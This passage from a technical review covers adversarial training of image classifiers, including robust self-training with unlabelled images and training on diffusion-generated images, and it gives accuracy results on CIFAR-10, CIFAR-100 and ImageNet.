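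Suppose there are 10,000 features, every entry of μ is 1, and σ is 10. A simple learner multiplies each training input by its label and uses the average of the results as its weights. With one training example, each weight is 1 plus noise ten times as large. The classifier is still right on about 84% of clean inputs, because most of the noise cancels over 10,000 features.

The noise in the weights doesn't cancel under attack, because an attacker with budget ε can move each feature in whichever direction lowers the correct class's score. The total drop is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so large random weights make the attack much stronger. With ε = 0.4, the classifier is right only about 1% of the time. Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise in the weights to 2 and raises robust accuracy to about 90%, and averaging 100 raises it above 99.9%.

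Schmidt and colleagues proved that this gap is general. If σ is at most a certain constant times d^(1/4), a single example is enough for a clean error of 1%. For robust learning, the number of examples n needed satisfies

$$c_1\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c_2\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The lower limit applies to every learning algorithm and every kind of classifier. With fewer examples, the expected robust accuracy is barely above 50%, which a classifier could reach by always predicting the same class.

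However, the size of the gap depends on the data. In a second problem, where all features are +1 or −1, as in Nakkiran's example, only linear classifiers need many more examples to be robust. Rounding the features first removes the gap.

Carmon and colleagues proved that the additional examples in the Gaussian problem don't need labels. In the example above, the classifier trained on one labelled input gives the correct pseudo-label to 84% of new inputs. The learner then multiplies all the new inputs by their pseudo-labels and averages them. Inputs with correct pseudo-labels contribute μ and the rest contribute −μ, so the average is roughly 0.68μ plus noise. The mistakes weaken the signal but leave its direction almost unchanged, so the learner needs a little over twice as many unlabelled inputs as labelled ones to get the same result.

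Their theorem guarantees the same thing with a much looser constant. Let n₀ be the number of labelled examples needed for modest clean accuracy. Reaching a robust error below 0.1% then takes at most 4ε²√(n₀d) labelled examples, or n₀ labelled and 288ε²√(n₀d) unlabelled ones. Uesato and colleagues proved a similar result that requires only one label.

These theorems explain why unlabelled images should improve robust accuracy, but not why RST should reduce the loss of clean accuracy. The problem they analyse has no such loss, because the same average of the data gives both a good standard classifier and a good robust one.

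### Why clean accuracy need not fall

Linear regression has a trade-off. In the earlier three-dimensional example, fitting an extra, correctly labelled point raised the standard error, because favouring a small norm does not account for which mistakes add most to that error.

The matrix Σ, which determines these costs, depends only on the inputs, so a learner can estimate it from unlabelled data. RST does this implicitly. In linear regression, the clean loss on the pseudo-labelled inputs is the average squared difference between the new model's predictions and the standard model's. With unlimited unlabelled data, the RST estimator solves

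$$\hat\theta_{\text{rst}} = \arg\min_\theta\; (\theta-\hat\theta_{\text{std}})^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\hat\theta_{\text{std}})$$

subject to two conditions. It must fit the labelled data exactly, and it must give the same prediction for every input and all its permitted perturbations. Among the parameter vectors that satisfy both, it picks the one whose predictions on typical inputs are closest to those of the standard estimator.

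In the example, the standard estimator is (0, 0, 1), the true vector is (1, 0, 1) and Σ = diag(1, 9, 1). The labelled point fixes the third component at 1, and the perturbed point requires the first two components, a and b, to sum to 1. RST therefore minimises a² + 9b² with a + b = 1. The minimum is at a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, so the RST estimate is (0.9, 0.1, 1).

| Estimator | Parameters | Standard error |
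|---|---|---|
| Standard | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Augmented | (½, ½, 1) | 2.5 |
| RST | (0.9, 0.1, 1) | 0.1² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.1 |

RST fits the same perturbed point as the augmented estimator, but its standard error is 25 times lower. It is also ten times lower than the standard estimator's, because the perturbed point contains useful information about the first component.

Raghunathan and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that, in this kind of problem, RST never has a higher standard error than the standard estimator. RST's robust error also equals its standard error, which is the lowest robust error possible for that model because an attacker can always leave the input unchanged.

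The first part follows from Pythagoras' theorem. If we measure squared distance between parameter vectors with Σ, an estimator's standard error is its squared distance from the true vector. RST moves from the standard estimator to the nearest vector that satisfies the conditions. The true vector also satisfies them, so the standard estimator, the RST estimator and the true vector form a right-angled triangle, and the standard error falls by the squared distance moved. In the example, that squared distance is 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9, so the error falls from 1 to 0.1.

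The theorem assumes that the true function is linear, the labels contain no noise, perturbations never change the correct answer and the learner knows Σ exactly. These assumptions guarantee that a perfectly accurate and robust model exists, but whether one exists for photographs is disputed.

The result is slightly weaker in a simulation with limited data. Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added 1,000 unlabelled points to the staircase problem, in which robust training on a small sample generalises badly. RST then had about the same test error as standard training, and they concluded that it "mostly eliminates" the trade-off.

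### Results on CIFAR-10

Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from internet search engines. They used a WideResNet-28-10 both for the pseudo-labels and for the final model. Each training batch had 128 labelled and 128 pseudo-labelled images, which stopped the much larger unlabelled set from dominating. Raghunathan and colleagues used the same images and architecture and compared several methods:

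| Method | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD adversarial training | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| RST with PGD training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| RST with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |
| Consistency training | 500,000 | 83.2% | 56.5% |

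RST raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 12.7 points with PGD training, and by 5.7 and 7.7 points respectively with TRADES. Existing methods can't produce both gains by using a smaller perturbation budget. On the trade-off curve that Hou and Liu measured for the same architecture, plain adversarial training with 91.8% clean accuracy has only about 35% robust accuracy.

The comparison with PGD training is imperfect because Mądry and colleagues trained the baseline, their published model, only on perturbed images, whereas the RST version gives half its weight to clean ones. This difference may explain some of the gain in clean accuracy, but probably not the higher robust accuracy. The paper also describes the attack as 20 PGD steps in one place and as 40 steps with five restarts in another.

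As a better control for TRADES, Carmon and colleagues trained the same network without the extra images and stopped when its robust accuracy on held-out images was highest. It reached 84.5% clean accuracy and 54.1% robust accuracy, compared with 89.7% and 62.5% for RST under the same attack of 40 steps and five restarts. Without early stopping, the network overfitted and its robust accuracy fell towards the end of training, which didn't happen with RST.

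Stronger data augmentation helped less than new images did. Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image, raised the robust accuracy of an overfitted baseline from 47.5% to 51.2%. AutoAugment, a learned set of image transformations, did not help.

A separate experiment shows that the improvement isn't just a product of weak attacks. Carmon and colleagues also trained networks to give stable predictions under random noise, then classified each test image by a vote over many noisy copies. This method, randomised smoothing, guarantees with high statistical confidence that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the prediction. The extra images raised the guaranteed accuracy for perturbations up to 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8%, and clean accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%.

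Two simpler uses of the same images fail, which shows why RST needs both kinds of loss on the pseudo-labelled images. Standard self-training, which omits the robust loss, raised clean accuracy by 0.4 points over the model that produced the pseudo-labels but gave no robustness. Consistency training, which omits the pseudo-labels and only penalises predictions that change under perturbation, had slightly higher robust accuracy than TRADES but lower clean accuracy. Carmon and colleagues suggest that a robust model is never accurate enough during training to learn much from its own predictions, so fixing the labels in advance helps.

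### Does it eliminate the trade-off?

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, RST reduces the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy but doesn't eliminate it. Its best clean accuracy is 91.8%, 3.4 points below standard training on the labelled images. That gap understates the trade-off, because the standard model had no extra images. Standard self-training with the same extra images reached 96.4%, 4.6 points above RST. Without extra images, the gap between standard and robust training was 7.9 points, so RST removed about two-fifths of it. The fraction is almost the same for TRADES, where the gap fell from 11.2 points to 6.7.

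Raghunathan and colleagues claim to eliminate the trade-off for linear regression only, and they leave open whether enough unlabelled data could eliminate it for neural networks.

At much smaller budgets, the cost does seem to disappear. With a smaller network, WideResNet-40-2, they found:

| Budget | Clean accuracy: standard training | Adversarial training | RST | Robust accuracy: adversarial training | RST |
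|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 94.6% | 94.2% | 95.6% | 85.6% | 88.7% |
| 2/255 | 94.6% | 92.7% | 95.2% | 77.9% | 83.5% |

Here adversarial training also gave equal weight to clean and perturbed images, so the comparison is fairer than the one at 8/255. The paper doesn't report standard self-training for this network. If standard self-training added 0.4 points, as it did on the larger network, it would reach about 95.0%, still slightly below RST.

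RST also closed the gap in clean accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, at a perturbation budget of 4/255. In Carmon and colleagues' experiments, clean accuracy was 96.6% with standard training and 94.7% with adversarial training. After they added 531,000 images with pseudo-labels, standard self-training and RST both reached 97.1%. With true labels for all the images, however, the standard model reached 98.2% and the robust one 97.5%. The gap may therefore have closed partly because errors in the pseudo-labels lowered the standard model's accuracy more than the robust model's.

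Training against some perturbations doesn't reduce clean accuracy, even without RST. Raghunathan and colleagues tested rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. One method tries ten random transformations of each training image and trains on the one that the model handles worst. It had a clean accuracy of 95.0%, against 94.6% for standard training, and a robust accuracy of 73.9%. Adding RST raised clean accuracy to 95.8% and robust accuracy to 75.1%, even though RST pulls the robust model towards the standard one, which had lower clean accuracy. With a single random transformation per image, RST raised clean accuracy from 95.1% to 95.8% and robust accuracy from 67.7% to 70.9%.

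These results support the view that a shortage of data causes part of the trade-off. They don't show whether more images would remove the rest at 8/255. Carmon and colleagues found that 100,000 unlabelled images gave about half the benefit of 500,000, which suggests diminishing returns. But they used the same training settings for every amount, and with 40,000 images the result was worse than with none, probably because the settings were unsuitable. They also trained for only 39,000 steps, or about ten passes over the pseudo-labelled images. Longer training or a larger network might get more out of the same images.

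### How many labels are necessary

SVHN also provides a direct test of how much the labels matter, because its 531,000 extra images come with true labels that researchers can hide:

| Training data for the robust model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD, 4/255) |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled images | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| The same, plus 531,000 with pseudo-labels | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| The same, plus 531,000 with true labels | 97.5% | 86.4% |

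Pseudo-labels gave 96% of the gain in robust accuracy and 86% of the gain in clean accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since the extra images are simpler than the test images and only 1.6% of the pseudo-labels were wrong.

Uesato and colleagues studied a harder setting with far fewer labels. They compared two ways of using an unlabelled image. The fixed-targets method is essentially RST with plain adversarial training. The online-targets method penalises the current model if its prediction changes under perturbation, much like consistency training. Fixed targets worked better on CIFAR-10, and a combination of the two, called UAT++, worked best.

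With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and 32,000 unlabelled ones, UAT++ reached a robust accuracy of 54.1% against a 20-step attack at 8/255. The best method without unlabelled images reached 32.5%, and training with true labels for all the images reached 55.5%. On SVHN, with 1,000 labels and a budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255), UAT++ reached 84.4%, compared with 66.0% for the best method without unlabelled images and 86.2% with true labels for all the images. The paper says that UAT++ captures over 95% of the improvement from true labels, but these figures give 94% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on SVHN. The percentages it reports for the two datasets, 97.6% and 97.9%, seem to be UAT++'s total accuracy divided by the total accuracy with true labels.

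Robust accuracy also hardly changed as the share of wrong pseudo-labels rose from 7% to 23%, and even with 48% wrong it was 6.3 points higher than without unlabelled images. A wrong label can still train a model to keep its prediction stable around an image. Clean accuracy is more sensitive to wrong labels. When Uesato and colleagues used standard training on pseudo-labels, clean accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for each additional percentage point of errors. So a method meant to recover clean accuracy needs more accurate pseudo-labels than one meant only to improve robustness.

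Carmon and colleagues found that RST with 8,000 labels matched the robust accuracy of TRADES with all 50,000, and that RST with 2,000 labels came within two points. However, they had used all 50,000 labels to choose the unlabelled images, so the number of labels needed is probably higher.

RST is most useful when labels are scarce. Raghunathan and colleagues reduced the labelled set to as little as a tenth of CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 2/255. RST had higher clean accuracy than standard training at every size. From the largest labelled sets to the smallest, its gain in clean accuracy over adversarial training roughly tripled, and its gain in robust accuracy rose from about 5 points to 15.

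### Where the images come from

Few of the 79 million Tiny Images show anything in the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so both groups had to select suitable ones. Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier with the ten CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh for everything else, represented by a million random Tiny Images. It distinguished CIFAR-10 images from other Tiny Images with 93.8% accuracy. They removed every image that closely resembled a CIFAR-10 test image, since training on copies of the test set would inflate the results. From the remaining 66 million, they took the 50,000 images per class that the classifier assigned most confidently. Many of the images classified as frogs or deer showed something else, but they estimate that 90–95% of the selected images were relevant.

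Irrelevant images make self-training less efficient. Carmon and colleagues proved that, in the Gaussian problem, the total number of unlabelled inputs required grows by a factor of 1/α² if only a fraction α of them are relevant, so the learner needs four times as many when half are relevant. In experiments with 500,000 images and a smaller network, a set with 80% relevant images worked about as well as the original selection, and one with 50% still gave a noticeable gain. Completely irrelevant images had almost no effect on adversarial training but harmed the models trained with random noise.

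Uesato and colleagues had more trouble. They first kept images whose search keywords matched a CIFAR-10 class, then ranked these by the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. They tested their models with both a 20-step attack and a stronger one called MultiTargeted:

| Method (WideResNet-34) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20 steps | Robust accuracy, MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
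| PGD adversarial training | 87.1% | 52.9% | 47.1% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 57.1% | 52.6% |
| UAT++, 100,000 extra images | 86.0% | 59.4% | 52.6% |
| UAT++, 200,000 extra images | 85.9% | 62.2% | 53.4% |
| UAT++, 500,000 extra images | 78.3% | 58.0% | 49.0% |

They blame the poor result with 500,000 images on the larger share of irrelevant ones. The best of these models beat TRADES by only about one percentage point in clean accuracy and by less than one point in robust accuracy under the stronger attack. A much deeper network raised this robust accuracy to 56.3%, but they didn't train a network of that depth with TRADES for comparison.

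The two groups used the same source of images and reached similar robust accuracies against a common attack, but Carmon and colleagues' model had about three points higher clean accuracy. Unlabelled images therefore don't automatically recover clean accuracy. The groups differed in image selection, batch size and loss function, and neither isolated the cause of the accuracy gap. One possible reason is that RST with TRADES has a loss term for fitting clean images, while UAT++ trains on perturbed images without one.

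CIFAR-10 is also an unusually favourable case, because its creators chose its images from Tiny Images. The unlabelled images therefore came from the same search engines as the test images and had the same size and style. For most other datasets, researchers would have to use unlabelled images that match the test images less closely.

That source, Tiny Images, is no longer available. Its creators, Bill Freeman, Antonio Torralba and Rob Fergus, took it offline in mid-2020 and asked researchers to delete their copies. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that the dataset contained racist and misogynistic labels, including a slur attached to nearly 2,000 images, and pornographic pictures taken without consent. Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020) credits the discovery to research by Abeba Birhane,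 then a PhD student in Dublin.

The creators blame an automated process that took its search terms from WordNet, a large database of English words, in a statement reproduced by The Next Web (2020). They also say the images are too numerous and too small for people to check reliably. According to Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist sexist vulgar labels*, the withdrawal is permanent. Researchers who respect it can't repeat the main CIFAR-10 experiments with the original images. Later work has largely replaced collected images with generated ones.

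## Adversarial training on generated images

After Tiny Images was withdrawn, researchers turned to generated images. A DeepMind team described the approach in two 2021 papers, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, by Rebuffi and colleagues, and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, by Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues. The team generated its images with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. It produces a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

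The recipe has three steps:

1. Train a diffusion model and a standard classifier on the original training set only.
2. Generate a million or more images and label them. The DeepMind team used the standard classifier's predictions as labels. Later researchers mostly ask the diffusion model for an image of a particular class and use that class as the label.
3. Train a new classifier adversarially on a mixture of original and generated images.

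The third step usually uses TRADES, and original images often make up 20% or 30% of each batch. When the labels come from a standard classifier, the method is robust self-training with generated images instead of collected ones.

### Why it can help without new photographs

Generated images can improve adversarial training even though a generator trained on 5,000 photographs of frogs has no other information about frogs, apart from the assumptions built into its design. They help because adversarial training makes poor use of the original photographs. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 alone. By the end, its robust accuracy was nearly 60 points higher on training images than on test images. Its AutoAttack accuracy peaked at 54.4% early in training, then fell to 45.3% as the network overfitted.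 Training with a million generated images eliminated this decline.

Ordinary image augmentation rarely has this effect. Gowal and colleagues think this is because augmented images stay too close to the originals. To check, they found each new image's nearest neighbour among training images, test images and other new images, using a pre-trained network's features to measure distance. Of the images made by averaging pairs of training images, 90% were closest to a training image and 4% to a test image. Of the images generated by a diffusion model, 29% were closest to a training image and 29% to a test image. So the diffusion model fills in some of the space between training images, including places where unseen test images lie.

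They also proved that, for a classifier with unlimited capacity, three conditions are enough for generated images to work as well as real ones. The standard classifier must label every realistic image correctly. The generator must not produce perturbed versions of realistic images that fool this classifier. It must also have some chance of producing every kind of realistic image. These conditions still allow most of the generated images to look unrealistic.

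An experiment with very crude images supports this. Gowal and colleagues fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the pixels of each CIFAR-10 class and sampled a million blurry images. Robust accuracy rose by 0.9 points when these images made up 20% of each batch, but fell when they made up more than half. Real networks have limited capacity, so they benefit more from realistic images.

The labels can be imperfect too. A WideResNet-28-10 had a robust accuracy of 54.4% without generated images and 60.7% with a million of them labelled by a classifier with 95.7% clean accuracy. With labels from a classifier with 74.5% clean accuracy, robust accuracy was still 58.2%.

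The linear theory behind robust self-training only partly supports training on generated images, because it assumes that the input distribution is known. A generator only estimates this distribution from the same training set, so the benefit depends on the generator generalising better than an adversarially trained classifier, and the evidence for this is experimental.

### Clean and robust accuracy at each step

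| Source | Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier model (2020) | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 92.0% | 65.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |

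*CIFAR-10. "Best earlier model" means the best without extra data.*

The DeepMind team mainly wanted to improve robust accuracy, and their 100 million generated images raised it by 9.0 points but clean accuracy by only 3.5. On CIFAR-100, a million images raised robust accuracy from 30.0% to 33.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 60.9% to 60.5%. On ImageNet, robust accuracy rose by 0.9 points and clean accuracy stayed at 68.7–68.8%. Collected images were still better for clean accuracy. The leading CIFAR-10 model that used them reached 92.2% clean accuracy, with about the same robust accuracy as Gowal and colleagues' best model.

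Wang and colleagues replaced the 2020 diffusion model, DDPM, with a newer one called EDM. This time clean and robust accuracy rose by about the same amount, 4.5 and 4.6 points. They also ran the best available test of what the images contribute, by varying only their number while keeping the network and the amount of training fixed:

| Generated images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
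| None | 84.6% | 54.4% |
| 50,000 | 86.2% | 55.7% |
| 200,000 | 89.7% | 59.9% |
| 1 million | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| 50 million | 91.2% | 64.5% |

*WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, 400 epochs; best results during training.*

Adding a million generated images raised clean accuracy by 6.6 points and robust accuracy by 9.0 with the same amount of training. Another 49 million added almost nothing to clean accuracy. Longer training helped more. With 20 million images, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised clean accuracy by about 1.3 points and robust accuracy by about 3.6.

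The gain in clean accuracy comes partly from better labels. Wang and colleagues compared images that EDM generated for a requested class with images that it generated without specifying a class and that were then pseudo-labelled. At the best setting for each, requested-class images gave 91.1% clean accuracy and 63.4% robust accuracy, while pseudo-labelled images gave 89.8% and 62.5%. Image quality doesn't explain this difference. Quality is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images in the feature space of an image-recognition network, with lower values being better. Requested-class images with an FID of 2.5 still gave 91.0% clean accuracy, more than the best pseudo-labelled set, which had an FID of 2.0.

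Wang and colleagues' pseudo-labelled images, with an FID of 2.6, gave 89.4% clean accuracy. This was two points more than Rebuffi and colleagues reached in 2021 on the same network with DDPM images, whose FID is about 3.2. Some of the improvement probably came from label smoothing, which Wang and colleagues also used. Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class, and by itself it added 0.7 points of clean accuracy. CutMix and other augmentations, covered in the next section, gave no useful gain once there were a million generated images.

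The recipe also allows clean accuracy to be raised with less loss of robustness. With a million generated images, lowering the TRADES weight β from 5 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 91.1% to 92.5% and reduced robust accuracy by only one point. Raising β to 8 lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

Wang and colleagues first trained EDM only on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and clean accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. With a version of EDM trained on all of ImageNet, it reached 65.2%. Most of that larger gain must come from the additional real photographs used to train EDM, so it isn't evidence that a dataset can be improved using only images generated from it.

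### A scaling law with a data-quality term

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied how far more computing power could take this recipe. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, using almost every image only once. The images came from three generators with different settings, and their FID ranged from 1.65 to 35.5. With the fitted constants filled in, the main formula is

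$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

Here L is the TRADES loss on the test set with β = 5, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and F is their FID. A larger network reduces the first term, and more images reduce the second. Only better images can reduce the third. Bartoldson and colleagues convert the loss to a robust accuracy of approximately 1.26 − 0.75L. This is accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack, which gives figures about one point higher than AutoAttack.

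For a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters, trained on 100 million images with an FID of 1.65, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56. They add up to a loss of 0.73, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of 71%. An infinitely large network with unlimited images of the same quality would still have a loss of 0.56, or 84% robust accuracy. With perfect images (F = 0), that minimum loss would fall to 0.48, or about 90% robust accuracy.

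According to the formula, Wang and colleagues' network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. Using the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size on more images, which raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.7% to 71.6%. Their best model, a WideResNet-94-16, was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, drawn mostly from 300 million different generated ones. It reached 73.7% under AutoAttack and 93.7% clean accuracy, only 0.4 points above Wang and colleagues' clean accuracy. The formula doesn't predict clean accuracy separately, because its loss combines clean and robust performance.

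Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance under attack would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That is about 700 million times the compute used to train their best model, and would take 25,000 high-end GPUs roughly 3,000 years. They conclude that progress requires better algorithms and architectures.

Such a long extrapolation from one dataset and one family of networks is very uncertain, and FID is an imperfect measure of usefulness. A generator that copied the training set would score almost perfectly but add nothing. Gowal and colleagues found that images from StyleGAN2, another kind of generator, had a better FID than the DDPM images (2.6 against 3.2) but gave lower robust accuracy (58.2% against 60.7%). Huang and colleagues also doubt that image quality is the main reason the recipe works, and cite earlier evidence that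 diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones.

### Perturbed images that people misread

Part of the predicted ceiling may come from the test itself. AutoAttack fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of these images. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy across all 10,000 would be 90.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore estimate that roughly 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label.

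The true share is probably nearer 7%, because the three people also misclassified some of the unmodified images. The attack lowered their accuracy on this set by about 25 points, which is some 660 images, or 6.6% of the test set. In a separate count, Bartoldson and colleagues treated an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3%) were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced something that looked like another class, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. On the remaining 9,273 images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.5% and the estimated human accuracy was 96.5%.

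Three colleagues are a very small sample, and the attack targeted the network rather than human vision. The close match between the human estimate and the predicted ceiling could be a coincidence. Still, the images show that a budget of 8/255 can sometimes change what a picture appears to depict. Yang and colleagues measured distances between classes only on existing images, so their results don't rule this out.

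Attacks that make an image look partly like another class could lower clean accuracy if they also do this during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that looks partly like a dog after ten PGD steps. Adversarial training would teach the network to call it a horse, which could make the network worse at recognising real dogs. Bartoldson and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens or how much it reduces accuracy. Giving such images a smaller perturbation budget, as some methods described later do, might help.

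### Vision transformers

The networks discussed so far are convolutional, which means they process an image through small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer instead divides the image into patches and learns how they all relate. Transformers usually need more training data, so they had done poorly in adversarial training on small datasets. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained them on Wang and colleagues' 50 million images.

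Adding generated images to the training data raised both clean and robust accuracy by about 17 percentage points. A ViT-B/2 transformer trained for 1,000 epochs on only the original CIFAR-10 images had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy (PGD-40 at 8/255). When 90% of the training images were generated, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%. It did almost as well when trained only on generated images.

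After 10,000 epochs, the larger ViT-L/2 had 95.8% clean accuracy and 75.0% AutoAttack accuracy. It has fewer parameters than Bartoldson and colleagues' best network and was trained on images of slightly lower quality. Their scaling law predicts only about 72% under AutoAttack for a WideResNet with the same size and amount of training, so the law's constants evidently depend on the architecture. On CIFAR-100, ViT-L/2 reached 82.5% clean accuracy and 44.1% robust accuracy, compared with 75.2% and 42.7% for Wang and colleagues' best model.

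Much of the advantage in clean accuracy comes from a lower β. When Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 with β = 5, the value Wang and colleagues had used for their networks, its clean accuracy was 93.4%, about the same as that of the much larger WideResNet-70-16. With β = 2, clean accuracy rose to 95.2% and robust accuracy didn't fall (71.2%, against 71.0% with β = 5).

Larger datasets don't necessarily have the same effect without adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 vision models, nearly all without any defence, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured how often colour changes, geometric overlays, image corruptions and similar attacks caused errors on images the models had classified correctly. The error rate fell by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training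 data, but larger datasets usually went with larger models. After separating the two effects, they attributed a fall of only 0.5 points to a tenfold increase in data and 12.5 points to a tenfold increase in model size. Careful selection of images also seemed to matter more than their number. The attacks use no gradients and aren't limited to a small perturbation budget, so the results can't be compared with AutoAttack accuracy.

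### Using the diffusion model's internal features

All these methods use only the diffusion model's finished images. Huang and colleagues also use the activations the model computes while removing noise. They found that a simple classifier built on these activations is less sensitive to fine-grained noise than a standard network, though it still has little robustness at 8/255. Their method, diffusion representation alignment (DRA), trains the robust classifier to produce similar features.

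For each training image x, the program attacks the classifier as usual to get a perturbed image x̂, and records the classifier's features h(x̂). It also adds a little noise to the clean image, passes it through the frozen diffusion model together with its label, and records the activations r(x). A small extra network g translates the classifier's features into the format of the diffusion model's. The complete loss is

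$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{TRADES}} - \lambda\,\cos\big(g(h(\hat x)),\, r(x)\big)$$

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and λ is 1.2. Lowering this loss pulls the features of the attacked image towards those the diffusion model computes for the clean one. After training, the diffusion model and the extra network are no longer needed, so the classifier runs as fast as before.

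| Dataset and network | Generated images | Clean accuracy, without → with DRA | AutoAttack, without → with DRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.6% → 89.2% | 55.3% → 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.1% → 92.3% | 63.4% → 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.4% → 93.2% | 67.3% → 67.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.4% → 95.1% | 71.3% → 72.0% |
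| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 68.3% → 69.9% | 35.7% → 36.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B/2 | 1 million | 68.5% → 70.0% | 36.5% → 37.4% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | None | 71.9% → 74.5% | 49.4% → 51.8% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.4% → 76.3% | 54.3% → 56.4% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | None | 73.8% → 76.2% | 51.6% → 53.0% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.7% → 76.9% | 54.9% → 55.5% |

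*Budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. ConvNeXt-B is a modern convolutional network.*

DRA raises clean accuracy more than robust accuracy in most of these comparisons, which is unusual for this line of research. The gain is largest without generated images and shrinks as more are added, so the benefits of the two uses of the diffusion model partly overlap. On ImageNet, the networks started from DINOv3, a model pre-trained on other images, so these results don't come from ImageNet data alone. DRA also raised clean accuracy from 70.7% to 73.8% for a ViT-B/16 trained from scratch.

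Alignment does not help with every set of features. When Huang and colleagues used features from a classifier trained on equally noisy images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62.6%, compared with 63.4% without alignment. On ImageNet, alignment with three other pre-trained models, including DINOv3 itself, made training collapse.

Other changes to the loss may recover clean accuracy without more images. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports 89.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 and only 50,000 generated images, 3.1 points more than a competing method trained on the same images.

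### Computing cost

Adversarial training takes much more compute than standard training, even without generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues measure compute in forward passes, where one pass is a single run of the network on an image. A standard training step takes about three. With TRADES and ten PGD steps, it takes about 27: 21 to build the perturbed image, two to compute the loss and four to update the weights. Generated images don't increase the compute per step, but the best results require many more steps. At the speed Wu and colleagues report, their longest ViT-L/2 run, on a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images, would take about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

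DRA adds about 4% to training time on CIFAR and 13% on ImageNet. On four H100 GPUs, Huang and colleagues needed about 20 minutes per ImageNet epoch, or about 33 hours for a full 100-epoch run. All their experiments together took an estimated 6,000 GPU hours.

### The remaining gap

On CIFAR-10, the recipe recovers most of the clean accuracy that a WideResNet-28-10 loses in adversarial training. Hou and Liu measured 95.4% clean accuracy with standard training. Wang and colleagues' version of the network reached 84.6% with TRADES alone and 92.4% with 20 million generated images and longer training, which narrows the gap to standard training from about 11 points to 3. DRA reduces it to just over 2.

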